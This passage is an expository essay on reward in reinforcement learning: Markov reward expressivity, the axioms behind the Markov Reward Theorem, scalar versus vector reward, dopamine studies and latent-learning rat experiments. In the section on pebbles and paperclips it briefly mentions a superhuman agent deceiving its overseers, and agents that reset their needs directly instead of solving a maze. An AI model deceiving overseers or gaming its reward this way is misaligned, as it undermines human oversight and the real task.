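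If "*a* in both" and "*b* in both" are both optimal, then *a* and *b* are both best actions in each state. Bob therefore loses nothing by taking *a* in one state and *b* in the other, so the mixed policies are optimal too. A Markov reward can't make the value of *b* in state 2 depend on what Bob did in state 1.

Suppose a reward counts half as much for each step it is delayed. The table gives each policy's return from its first pass through the two states, under three rewards that Alice might try. Each later pass repeats these numbers at a quarter of the previous pass's weight, so the ranking doesn't change.

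| Policy (state 1, state 2) | Every action pays 1 | Only *a* pays 1 | *a* pays 2 in state 1, *b* pays 4 in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *a* | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| *b*, *b* | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| *a*, *b* | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| *b*, *a* | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In every column, the two acceptable policies have the same total as the two mixed ones, because each pair uses each action once in each state. So Alice can't give both acceptable policies a higher return than both mixed ones, even if the acceptable policies have different returns.

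That leniency does help with some other tasks. If Alice accepts every policy except "*b* in both", the reward in the middle column works. The three acceptable policies earn 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and the fourth earns 0. No reward gives the three acceptable policies the same value and the fourth a lower one.

### Checking whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable reward for a task in a finite environment, or determine that none exists. For each relevant policy, the algorithms compute how often Bob would take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. In the example, "*a* in both" has a discounted count for *a* of 4/3 in state 1 and 2/3 in state 2. The policy's return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the corresponding unknown reward, so each of Alice's demands becomes a linear equation or inequality.

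A linear program then searches for rewards that meet all the requirements by the widest possible margin. In the example, "*a* in both" must have the same value as "*b* in both" and exceed the value of each mixed policy by the margin. But the values of the mixed policies add up to exactly twice the value of "*a* in both", so the margin can't be more than zero, and the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

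For a set of acceptable policies, the program needs to compare them only with the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state. A series of improvements, each changing one state, can turn any unacceptable policy into an optimal one. Since the optimal policy is acceptable, the series must include one of these neighbours, which is at least as good as the policy the series started from. Acceptable policies that beat all the neighbours therefore beat every unacceptable policy.

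The algorithms run in polynomial time if rewards may take any value. If Alice has to choose rewards from a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method. She also has to know which environment Bob will act in, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

Abel and colleagues generated 200 random tasks for each setting, each a set of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks could not be expressed by any reward, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks thus also occur outside specially built examples, though these environments are tiny and Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may not hold in others.

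### Giving the state a memory

Alice's problem disappears if Bob's state includes his last action. There are then five states: the start, and each of the two original states after *a* or after *b*. Alice gives a reward of 1 whenever Bob repeats his last action and 0 otherwise. If he always chooses *a*, he receives 0 and then 1 at every later step, which is worth 1 under the same discount. Always choosing *b* is worth the same. The mixed policies never repeat an action and earn nothing, and if Bob changes action once along the way, he misses one reward. The reward is still Markov because it depends only on the current state and action, but the state now includes his last action.

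In 1996, *Rewarding Behaviors* described an algorithm that automatically adds the necessary memory to the state when a reward depends on the past. Abel, Barreto and colleagues returned to the idea after the 2021 theorem in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (2022), and their procedure removes the two-state counterexample. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* accordingly recommends the 2021 algorithms for detecting when a state description omits something the task needs.

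Adding memory can greatly increase the number of states. Remembering the last ten actions in a world with two actions takes about a thousand copies of every state. The goal also affects what Bob has to know. Under any Markov reward on the original two states, he can act optimally without remembering anything, but once Alice rewards repetition, he has to remember his last action.

Memory doesn't help when Alice cares about states that Bob never reaches. Suppose she wants him to take the ring road every day and also to be a courier who would ring his bell if he ever crossed the bridge. Whatever rewards she chooses, a policy of ringing the bell there and a policy of not ringing it produce the same trips and therefore the same return.

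### Five conditions on a goal

Abel and colleagues suspected that axioms of rationality could identify exactly which tasks a reward can express. Two years later, Bowling and colleagues, including Abel, used such axioms to do this. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions and a lottery gives each history a probability. The environment isn't part of the goal, and a policy matters only through the histories it leads to. This definition excludes the preference about the bell, because both policies give the same lottery.

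They then give five axioms that a preference must satisfy for a Markov reward to match it. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used them in the 1940s to justify maximising expected utility.

Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. A person can be indifferent between an apple and a banana, but cannot have no view. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which Abel co-wrote, gives the example of a walk on the beach and eating breakfast, which a person may be unable to compare on a common scale. Improving one option slightly can distinguish this from a tie. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly warmer beach would make the person prefer the walk, but someone who finds them incomparable would still have no preference.

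Transitivity rules out circular preferences, such as those of an employer who prefers the bridge to the ring road, the ring road to the towpath, and the towpath to the bridge. No reward signal can express these preferences, because the bridge would need a higher number than itself.

Independence requires that someone who prefers one option to another still prefer it when both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. Someone may prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of getting nothing, so under independence the preference should not have changed. The economist Maurice Allais made reversals of this kind famous.

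The continuity axiom requires that if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. An infinitely bad outcome breaks this axiom. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider a preference under which any chance of a critically unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than any safe lottery. Suppose the employer prefers an early parcel to a late one and regards the courier's death as such an outcome. Early delivery is then better than late delivery if it carries no chance of death, but worse if it carries even a one-in-a-billion chance, so there is no probability of death at which the two are equally good.

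Bowling and colleagues added the fifth axiom, temporal *γ*-indifference. Put the same event *t* in front of two futures *A* and *B*. The axiom requires that the gap between them shrink by a factor *γ*(*t*) between 0 and 1, which may depend on the event but not on the futures. In terms of utility,

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[\,u(A)-u(B)\,]$$

Bowling and colleagues state this requirement without numbers, as indifference between two lotteries. When *γ*(*t*) is 1, for example, the agent must be indifferent between a coin flip that gives "*t* then *A*" or "*B*" and one that gives "*t* then *B*" or "*A*".

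Multiplying by a factor that can't be negative can't reverse a ranking. But a person might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days. Delaying both payments by 100 days reverses the preference, which breaks the axiom. Alice's two-state task also breaks it, because she prefers another *a* after *a* and another *b* after *b*.

### What the theorem guarantees

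The Markov Reward Theorem states that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward and a discount match it. The proof from axioms to reward is short. The first four axioms give every history a utility *u*, and one can set the utility of the empty history to zero. Taking *B* in the fifth axiom to be the empty history turns the equation into

$$u(t\cdot A)=u(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

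If *u*(*t*) is the reward for event *t*, this is the usual rule that a history's value is its first reward plus the discounted value of the rest.

The reward is unique apart from its scale, and it ranks mediocre policies as accurately as good ones. Because the preference is defined without reference to an environment, the same reward is correct in any environment with those observations and actions. The discount may vary from event to event, and a discount of zero ends an episode. Bowling and colleagues credit Silviu Pitis with showing in 2019 that a fixed discount can't capture every preference we might call rational. They also give an algorithm that recovers the reward by sorting short histories and finding break-even probabilities, though it needs someone who can answer every comparison consistently.

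A scalar reward exists even without the fifth axiom. At each step, it equals the amount by which that step raises the utility of the agent's history. This reward may depend on the whole history, so it is Markov only if the state contains enough of that history. In principle, adding memory to the state can therefore fix violations of the fifth axiom, but not of the other four.

Reward signals can express only some goals that involve risk. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use the example of a policy that reliably earns 5 points, which a cautious designer might prefer to an even chance of 11 or nothing. They prove that a Markov reward can't express such caution about the total return. But if the caution comes from valuing each extra point less than the last, the preference satisfies the first four axioms, and a Markov reward can express it without discounting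 once the running total is added to the state.

Bowling and colleagues give an example of a goal that penalises variance. An agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between an action that gives a reward of 0 and one that gives 1. If the penalty is strong enough, its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues trace the difficulty with this goal to the fifth axiom and suggest enlarging the state, which makes this policy possible.

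But the penalty also breaks independence. Suppose the score is the mean minus three times the variance. A sure 2 then beats a sure 1, but a coin flip between 2 and 0 scores −2, while a coin flip between 1 and 0 scores −0.25. Mixing each option with the same chance of nothing reverses the preference, and giving the agent memory cannot fix that. A designer can write a reward that the best policy maximizes here, but not one that ranks every lottery as the penalty does.

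### Objections to the axioms

Some critics accept the theorem but deny that sensible goals have to satisfy its axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* makes this case against completeness and independence. Abel and his co-authors argue that anyone who writes a reward function commits the goal to all five axioms and should ask each time whether that is appropriate. They suggest other ways of stating goals alongside reward, such as constraints and logical formulas.

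Bowling and colleagues offer a partial reply by distinguishing how people behave from the goals they pursue. Psychologists have found many departures from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, and a person who sees that her preferences are circular will usually call it a mistake. But the reply is weak against someone who stands by a preference after thinking about it. An employer who will not accept any chance of a death in exchange for punctuality is unlikely to think he has made a mistake.

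His case has a more exact answer. Shakerinava and colleagues build on a result from the 1950s by Melvin Hausner, who showed that one can still maximise expected utility without continuity, but utility becomes a list of numbers compared in order, like words in a dictionary. With a single infinitely bad outcome, two numbers are enough: first the probability of staying safe, then the ordinary return to break ties. This does what the employer asked, but perhaps not what he wanted, because if every route carries a slightly different risk of death, ties never occur and punctuality never matters.

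*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) disputes the scope of the independence axiom instead. Many reinforcement learning algorithms add an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping choices random. If independence covers the agent's own coin flips, a courier with two equally good routes should gain nothing by choosing between them at random, so the bonus violates the axiom. If independence applies only to chance in the environment, the bonus is consistent with the axioms and follows from the paper's full set of them.

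*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) also accepts the theorem on its own terms, but questions whether it covers the goals of living things. An organism regulates its temperature and moves towards food to survive long enough to reproduce. The paper regards this open-ended process as goal-directed behaviour that the reward hypothesis was not designed to capture. If that is right, the squirrel's satiation may be a poor guide to its purposes, though the squirrel could still learn from that signal.

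### What follows for reward-is-enough

The reward-is-enough hypothesis requires only that maximising some reward takes the full range of abilities. Without memory, no Markov reward can express Alice's two-state task, but an agent could still need navigation and engineering to maximise a count of pebbles. A counterexample would have to concern the abilities themselves, for instance by showing that in a given world an agent could do equally well on every reward without language.

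Skalse and Abate show that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. The reward can be 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other. So if intelligent behaviour in some world amounts to such a policy, a reward for it exists. This does not settle the matter in the hypothesis's favour, because whoever designs this reward would already have to know what an intelligent agent would do in every state, and Silver and colleagues set aside this way of producing abilities by rewarding them directly.

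Skalse and Abate think a reward must do more than make one policy optimal to express a task. In a complex environment, an agent will probably never find the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank the flawed policies the agent might learn instead. The same reasoning applies to the conjecture that learners will become intelligent in practice, because a learner that can collect nearly all of the reward with simple habits has little to gain from more intelligent behavior.

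The Markov Reward Theorem doesn't support the reward-is-enough hypothesis either. It guarantees that a reward can rank outcomes as a rational designer would, but it doesn't establish which abilities an agent needs to achieve the top-ranked outcomes. Abel and colleagues leave to future work whether reward can produce the right attributes of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

The limits on what reward can express matter more for the system that Silver and Sutton proposed in 2025, in which users steer an agent by shaping its reward. An agent might become highly intelligent by maximising one number and still be unable to pursue a user's goal through reward, if the user won't give up any of one thing for any amount of another. The limits also matter for the argument based on McCarthy's definition. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and no reward can express some goals, then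 solving reinforcement learning would not by itself cover all of intelligence.

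## The case for several rewards instead of one

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew and colleagues accept that maximising reward can produce intelligence, but they deny that the reward can be a single number. They argue that an intelligent agent usually has several conflicting objectives, so it should receive a vector reward, with one number for each objective.

Silver and colleagues listed seven abilities that they said one reward would produce. Vamplew and colleagues concede two of them, imitation and the combined ability "knowledge and learning". They say several rewards might make these more efficient, but one is enough. They also grant that a single reward can produce language, though not everything people do with it, such as persuading someone without losing their trust. They dispute social intelligence, generalisation to new tasks, and perception, where an agent has to weigh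 the effort of looking against the harm of being wrong.

Vamplew and colleagues concede less about knowledge than it sounds, because Silver and colleagues define knowledge so broadly. The concession doesn't cover generalisation, which includes whether an agent could use what it knows for another goal.

### Ten parcels, or four and four

"Reward is enough" says that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Some compromises are out of reach of any weights, though.

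Suppose the courier now has two customers, the bakery and a pharmacy on the far side of town. If she spends the day on the bakery, she delivers ten parcels there and none to the pharmacy, written A = (10, 0). A day on the pharmacy gives B = (0, 10). If she serves both, she loses time riding between them and delivers only four parcels to each, or C = (4, 4). Her employer judges each day by the customer who gets fewer parcels, so he prefers C.

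Suppose a bakery parcel is worth *w* points and a pharmacy parcel 1 − *w*, where *w* is between 0 and 1. A earns 10*w*, B earns 10(1 − *w*), and C earns 4 for any *w*. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is at least a half, so A or B always earns at least 5 and C never earns the most. If serving both customers had brought (6, 6), C would have earned the most for any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6. But (4, 4) lies below the straight line from A to B, which passes through (5, 5). Vamplew and colleagues make the general point using the Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Where the front bends inwards, no choice of weights makes an option there the best.

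The employer can still get C with a single reward by paying the courier the smaller of her two totals at the end of the day, so that A and B earn 0 and C earns 4. The example counts against weighted sums, not scalar reward in general. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (2022), Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley grant that a non-linear formula of this kind can work, but they object to its drawbacks.

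One drawback is that the courier learns slowly because she hears nothing until evening. The employer can avoid this by giving her a point whenever the smaller total goes up. She then gets nothing for the first bakery parcel and one point for the first pharmacy parcel, and she still ends the day with 4 points.

A second drawback is harder to avoid. If she has delivered three parcels to the bakery and one to the pharmacy by noon, her best next trip depends on those totals as well as on where she is. So her state has to include them, just as Bob's had to include his last action.

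The third cost concerns averages. The courier could toss a coin each morning and follow A or B, which brings each customer 5 parcels a day on average. That is better than C for both. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that when an agent may randomise, the averages it can reach form a convex set, which has no inward bends, and weighted sums can then find every Pareto-optimal policy. By that standard C is simply a poor plan. Whether the coin is any good depends on what the employer meant:

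| Plan | Equal weights | Smaller total each day, averaged | Smaller of the two average totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, bakery only | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B, pharmacy only | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C, both | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The coin is the best plan if both customers care only about the yearly total, but it is useless if the pharmacy's patients need their medicine every day, because one customer gets nothing each day. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley point out that an agent given a ready-made daily score can only maximise the average of that score, whereas an agent that sees both counts can aim for either column. Equal weights don't help, since they rate the coin no higher than a year of bakery trips. Rewarding the courier once a year with the smaller total would work, and she would then alternate between A and B, but she'd have to keep a tally all year.

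Some rules score a policy by its average result on each objective, and the score rises whenever any of those averages improves. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the best policy under such a rule mixes at most as many fixed policies as there are objectives. With two customers, for example, the courier needs at most two routines.

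A single number can't represent some preference orderings. One example from Vamplew and colleagues is lexicographic ordering, which compares options on the top priority first and uses the next priority only to break ties. The employer who wouldn't trade any risk of death for punctuality orders outcomes this way. Vamplew and colleagues also claim that vector reward is the general case, because a scalar is a vector with one entry, so an agent built for many rewards can handle one.

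That is true, but a vector doesn't tell an agent what to do until something ranks the vectors. In the agents that Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recommend, a utility function does this, usually by turning the vector into a number. They say themselves that the conversion also happens in their approach, only inside the agent. I think most of the disagreement is therefore about what the agent gets to see before the conversion. (It is an old one: by their account, Sutton said after a talk of theirs in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".)

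### When the employer changes his mind

Suppose the pharmacy hires its own courier, and the employer now counts only bakery parcels. Plan A is now worth 10, B is worth 0 and C is worth 4. A courier who has learned only each plan's old value remembers 0, 0 and 4. She sees no difference between ten bakery parcels and staying in bed, so she keeps choosing C until she happens to try A again. A courier who has learned both parcel counts for each plan can switch to A the same morning.

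A weighted sum loses information in the same way. If a pharmacy parcel had counted half as much as a bakery parcel, plan C's reward would have been 6, which could equally have come from six bakery parcels or twelve pharmacy parcels.

Vamplew and colleagues conclude that an agent that has observed only its current reward has no basis for adapting when that reward changes a lot. They propose multi-policy learning, in which the agent follows the policy that suits its current priorities and uses the same experience to learn policies for other priorities. When its priorities change, it switches to another policy.

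The objective does limit what the agent learns here, but the comparison is a little unfair. The agent with several rewards is told its new utility function, while the agent with one reward has to discover the change from the rewards it receives. Vamplew and colleagues grant that a model-based agent could keep its knowledge of how the world responds to its actions, but say it would still need many observations of the new reward. In a goal swap it wouldn't need any of these observations, because the planner is given the new goal. A courier whose world model predicts parcels delivered could find plan A at once, even if her old pay was a single number.

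She may also have seen the parcel counts all along, since the end-of-day reward works properly only if the state includes them. But an agent that learns only values has no reason to store the counts separately, and a limited agent may drop them from its model too.

Vector reward helps an agent adapt to a new priority only if the agent already has some experience of that objective. A courier who has never ridden to the pharmacy can't know how many parcels she could deliver there. The designer must also have included the objective in the reward. If the employer starts to care about noise, a courier who has kept separate counts of bakery and pharmacy parcels is no better off than one who has kept a single total.

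### Pebbles, paperclips and a parrot

Silver and colleagues use the pebble collector to illustrate how much intelligence a simple reward could produce. Vamplew and colleagues compare it to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. They think maximising any single reward without restriction is dangerous, and they want designers to add rewards for safety, legality and ethics to the main one.

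They don't expect designers to get these right the first time, because people disagree about ethics and their priorities change. In their scheme, the agent learns policies for many possible trade-offs, chooses one and acts on it, and an overseer reviews the result and adjusts the choice. The agent could also explain itself, for example by saying that turning left took a few seconds longer but halved the risk of hitting someone. If a parrot got loose in an automated factory, and the system had never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, it could notice that it was unsure and call a person or shut down.

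Separate rewards make a bad trade-off easier to find and correct. In their work on agents that avoid side effects, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley found that, for some problems, tuning a single-reward agent to behave safely took much more time and effort than tuning a multi-reward one. But several rewards don't help with an objective nobody thought of. A pebble collector with a second reward for speed would be no safer, and a list of ten rewards can omit fresh water as easily as a single reward can. Vamplew and colleagues also admit that a superhuman agent might deceive its overseers.

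Another remedy from AI safety research is to have the agent satisfy a goal instead of maximising it without limit. However, limiting the reward doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents in a maze with a locked door three needs, added together into one reward with a fixed upper limit, and an action that reset the needs directly. The agents learned to solve the maze in 2 of 80 runs, against 71 of 80 without that action, although solving it would have earned them more reward than resetting the needs. Because the needs were combined, the experiment doesn't test vector reward, but it shows that a standard learner can fail even when the best policy is harmless.

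### Salt, bananas and juice

If Vamplew and colleagues are right, natural selection should have produced animals with several rewards. They list hunger, thirst, pain, sex and social contact, and note that one substance, salt, affects taste receptors, signals from the gut and sensors that monitor the blood.

One experiment with rats comes close to a goal swap. The rats learned that one lever came with sugary juice and another with extremely unpleasant salt water. The experimenters then put them in a state that mimics salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced, and they immediately approached the salt lever. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, point out that an animal with a single learned value for each lever would have kept avoiding the salt until it tasted it again and found it good.

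Their explanation is that the animal learns a separate value function for each kind of reward and combines them according to its present needs:

$$V(x)=\sum_i m_i\,V_i(x)$$

Here *x* is the situation, *Vᵢ* is the expected return of reward type *i*, and *mᵢ* is how much the animal currently needs that type. When a rat runs short of salt, the weight on salt changes, which changes the value of the lever without any new learning. Millidge and colleagues simulated an agent that wandered at random for 1,000 steps in a 6-by-6 grid with three kinds of reward. With equal weights, its combined values matched those of an ordinary learner that received the sum of the rewards. When the weights changed to 1, a half and 0, its combined values changed immediately. These values assume the agent keeps wandering at random, so they point it towards what it needs but don't guarantee the best route.

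The rats may keep separate values, or they may have learned a world model in which the lever brings salt, and planned with it once their bodies needed salt. Millidge and colleagues doubt the second explanation, partly because animals without a cortex, such as fruit flies, also adjust their behaviour to their needs. Either way, the rats had learned something that served a goal they didn't yet have.

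More direct evidence comes from dopamine neurons, which many researchers believe signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. If the brain had only one reward, all these neurons should respond alike to equally valued rewards. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from a monkey that saw pictures predicting juice or banana. All 19 recorded neurons responded to value, but the responses of 7 also depended on the type of reward, and none of 1,000 random reshufflings of the data produced that many. Most neurons signalled a mixture of the two types. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that 19 neurons from one animal is a small sample.

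Other studies support the same conclusion. *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* (Grove, Gray and colleagues, 2022) reported that some dopamine neurons respond more to food and others more to water. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors* describes earlier work in rats and people in which dopamine neurons responded when researchers replaced an expected reward with a different one of equal value. The recent review *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* says that a purely scalar account "appears insufficient", though it adds that part of the signal may regulate ongoing behaviour instead of driving learning.

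Varied signals don't have to mean several rewards, however. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* discusses a model with one reward, in which each neuron calculates its error from different information about the situation. *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* shows in a simulated network that dopamine could carry several errors at once, but not whether it does.

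Some evidence suggests that an animal's current needs affect what it learns. In one study, fish that first met a stimulus when hungry later chose it much more often than an equally palatable one they had met when full. In another, animals trained while full to expect food after a cue later showed dopamine responses as if they had never learned the task. To account for this, Millidge and colleagues revised their model so that the prediction error for each reward is multiplied by the animal's current need for it. The revised model is less flexible than the first version, because an animal with no need for food would learn nothing about where food is. But the rats learned about salt before they needed it, perhaps because the water was too unpleasant to ignore.

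### One measure of fitness, many drives

Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution optimises a single thing, reproductive fitness. They stress that this is true of evolution and not of the animal, since no squirrel receives its fitness as a signal during its life. A squirrel instead has drives that tended to lead its ancestors to have offspring.

A defender of Silver and colleagues can say that a single measure, reproductive fitness, was enough to produce every intelligent animal. Vamplew and colleagues can respond that evolution did this by producing animals with many rewards. They grant that an artificial agent with a single reward might also develop internal rewards, but think it more practical for designers to supply them.

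Showing that animals have many drives isn't enough to refute scalar reward. Vamplew and colleagues argue that pain and hunger can't share one signal, because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. They also say the brain may have a "common currency" for value, but with exchange rates that change with the animal's condition. Neither point rules out a single reward number that depends on the animal's condition. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, which is otherwise critical of the reward hypothesis, concedes that a fixed formula can combine the drives and that the state can include how hungry the animal is.

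That paper's own objection is that a drive is often a limit to stay within, because extremes of body temperature and acidity are lethal. Suppose foraging brings 10 units of food a day at a 2% risk of death, hiding brings no food and no risk, and the animal must keep its average risk to 1%. Its best policy is to forage on half the days, chosen at random if it has no memory. A single reward would have to subtract some amount of food for each percentage point of risk. If that amount is less than 5 units, the animal should always forage, and if it is more than 5, the animal should always hide. At exactly 5, every choice is equally good, so no amount makes foraging half the time better than both alternatives. This argument about limits on average risk is sound, but it isn't clear that any animal has such a limit. Natural selection might just as well favour trading food against risk at a rate that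 depends on how hungry the animal is.

The same paper argues that no scalar reward can represent an organism's terminal goal of surviving long enough to reproduce, because the goal is a threshold to meet and because it leads to forms of life, such as grass and grasshoppers, that nobody can rank. This seems to me to confuse comparing forms of life with comparing the options open to one organism. Grass and grasshoppers may well be incomparable, but a grasshopper never has to choose between them, and a reward of one point for each day alive would give it a good reason to avoid birds. The paper's argument about where rewards come from is more persuasive. An engineer chooses an artificial agent's reward, whereas an organism's drives come from its need to keep itself going, and attributing those drives to evolution doesn't explain how something that can survive and reproduce arose.

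### Agents that choose their own goals

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, doubts that a single ultimate objective accounts for all intelligence and suggests that the search for one may be misguided. Perhaps what matters in human intelligence is the ability to make up new objectives. His agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, but picks the goal itself, preferring those where it expects to do better than it currently predicts:

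$$U_g(s)=V_g(s)-\hat V_g(s)$$

For a goal *g*, *V* is the return the agent would get from situation *s* under its policy, and *V̂* is the agent's estimate of that return. Suppose the courier wants to reach a church tower before the bells ring. She estimates the goal's value at 0.3, but she can find a route that makes it worth 0.9, so the goal has an appeal of 0.6. Once she can ride the route reliably, her estimate matches the true value and the appeal falls to zero. A goal she knows she can never reach also has no appeal. So she keeps moving on to things she can't yet do but could learn.

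Children behave similarly. In one experiment that Gershman describes, four- and five-year-olds who had to fetch a pencil mostly took one within easy reach, but when asked to play a game to get one, they preferred pencils they had to jump for. In another, they walked straight to a box of stickers when told to get it, but most followed a spiral on the floor when told to play. They may have been choosing goals that taught them about their own abilities, or they may just have enjoyed jumping.

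The agent pursues one number at a time, so this isn't vector reward. Gershman notes that any such scheme can be rewritten as an ordinary task with a larger state that includes the agent's own condition, so it isn't strictly a counterexample to scalar reward either. He claims the advantage is practical, because the agent has a much smaller problem to solve once it has fixed a goal.

An agent like this should learn many things that no single outside goal requires, including the way to the church tower, but what it learns would still depend on how it picks its goals. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* that artificial agents with different internal rewards explore differently when their surroundings are noisy, as Aslanides' agents did in his maze. Gershman says his framework isn't yet a practical algorithm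 and leaves open whether it would work with a vast number of possible goals, so there is no trained agent yet on which to test a goal swap.

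## Learning a maze with and without a reward

In the 1920s, psychologists ran something close to a goal swap on rats. Many of them believed that an animal learns by linking a stimulus to a response, and that the link forms only if a reward follows the response. A hungry rat that turns left and finds food becomes more likely to turn left next time. On this view, a rat that wanders through a maze and finds nothing at the end should learn very little about it.

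### Rats that found no food

Blodgett tested this at Berkeley in 1929. His rats ran through a six-unit maze once a day, and he counted how often they entered blind alleys. Some found food at the end of every run, while others found none for the first six days and ate in their home cages a couple of hours later. Croake (1973), in *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*, a critical review of such experiments, reports that the second group entered as many blind alleys on the seventh day as on the first. Blodgett then put food at the end of the maze for them, and almost immediately they made as few errors as the rats he had fed there all along. He called this latent learning, meaning learning that doesn't show in an animal's behaviour until it has a use for it.

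Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a longer maze of 14 T-shaped units and three groups of hungry rats. One group found food on every daily run, one never did, and one found it only from the eleventh day. In Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on their data, the late-fed group did as well on day 12 as the group that had found food every day. Ormrod (2008), who adapted the same graph, adds that the late-fed rats later overtook the others, and that the late-fed and never-fed groups had both improved somewhat before the late-fed group first found food.

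The late-fed rats caught up with the always-fed rats overnight, after a single meal on day 11. A simpler explanation than reward strengthening the turns that came before it is that the late-fed rats already knew where most of the blind alleys were, and the food gave them a reason to avoid those alleys. Strengthening could have affected only the turns of that day's run, including the wrong ones, so the always-fed rats should have kept an advantage from their ten extra days of rewards.

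An objective can affect what an agent learns by three routes: experience, errors and limited capacity. Tolman and Honzik's experiment mainly tests the second, since all the rats ran the same maze but only some got food as a sign that they had run it well. Their experience wasn't quite equal, though. A rat with no reason to hurry keeps entering blind alleys, so the unrewarded rats had probably seen more of the maze by day 11, which may be why they later did better than the others.

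Rats can't be told that they have a new goal, so they had to learn it from the meal on day 11, which came with one more run through the maze. Other experimenters avoided this problem by changing the rats' needs. Spence and Lippitt let rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty run through a Y-shaped maze with food in one arm and water in the other. They then made the rats that had preferred the food side thirsty, and the rats that had preferred the water side hungry. According to Croake, a significant number took the correct arm. But when Spence and Lippitt reversed the needs the next day, the rats failed to change sides. One successful trip may already have started a habit. If the rats had just been relying on their memory of where the food and water were, they should have managed the second switch as easily as the first.

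Tolman and Gleitman came closer to a strict goal swap in 1949. They fed rats equally often in two boxes, one on each side of a T-shaped maze. They carried the boxes to another room, where each rat ate in one and got an electric shock in the other. Two hours later they put the boxes back and gave each rat one run. Of 25 rats, 22 turned away from the box where they had received the shock. The result shows that the rats had learned which turn led to which box, and could use that knowledge for a purpose they had never had in the maze. It doesn't show that animals can learn without reward, because these rats had learned the maze with food.

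### Failed replications and hidden rewards

Croake lists six studies that reproduced Blodgett's result with his design and two that didn't, by Reynolds in 1945 and by Meehl and MacCorquodale in 1949. Croake suggests that the failures may be due to the food. Blodgett had used a wet mash, while the later experimenters used dry pieces, and Tolman and others thought that rats have to learn to tell hunger from thirst. Reynolds's rats had also run in other mazes before. These explanations were made after the fact, but they are specific enough to test.

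Croake counts nine positive and two negative studies in which rats could explore an empty maze freely before the experimenters introduced food. His count is a little generous, because he treats as positive a study by Karn and Porter whose results, by his own description, went in the expected direction but were not statistically significant. Still, several of the positive results were large. Haney gave rats 72 hours in a maze over four nights, and at the start of their trials with food they made half as many errors as rats that had spent those nights in a plain rectangular passage.

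Whether rats can find shortcuts is a separate dispute. In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained rats on a roundabout route to food, then offered them many new paths, and reported that the rats favoured one leading towards the food. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that only a few of 46 later experiments reproduced the main effect, and concluded that this design can't establish that rats use a map to find shortcuts. This weakens claims about how much rats can infer about places they haven't been, but not the evidence for latent learning, because the unfed rats had already been through the alleys they later avoided.

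The more serious objection to latent learning is that the unfed rats were getting a reward. An experimenter lifted them out at the end of the maze, and they went back to a cage where they would be fed. In 1940, Buxton tried to remove this reward. He let rats explore the maze for three nights, putting them in and taking them out at various points so that no box became the way out. He then let each rat eat a few bites in the food box and put it at the start. The rats that had explored still found their way back to the food better than rats that had not.

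Buxton's design doesn't control for rewards inside the maze. MacCorquodale and Meehl let hungry rats explore a copy of Blodgett's maze without food or water, and the rats came to avoid the blind alleys anyway. They concluded that getting out of a blind alley was itself rewarding. That would explain the slight improvement Ormrod notes in the unfed rats, but it less easily explains the sudden improvement after food was introduced. If escaping from blind alleys had taught the rats to avoid them, they should have been avoiding them already.

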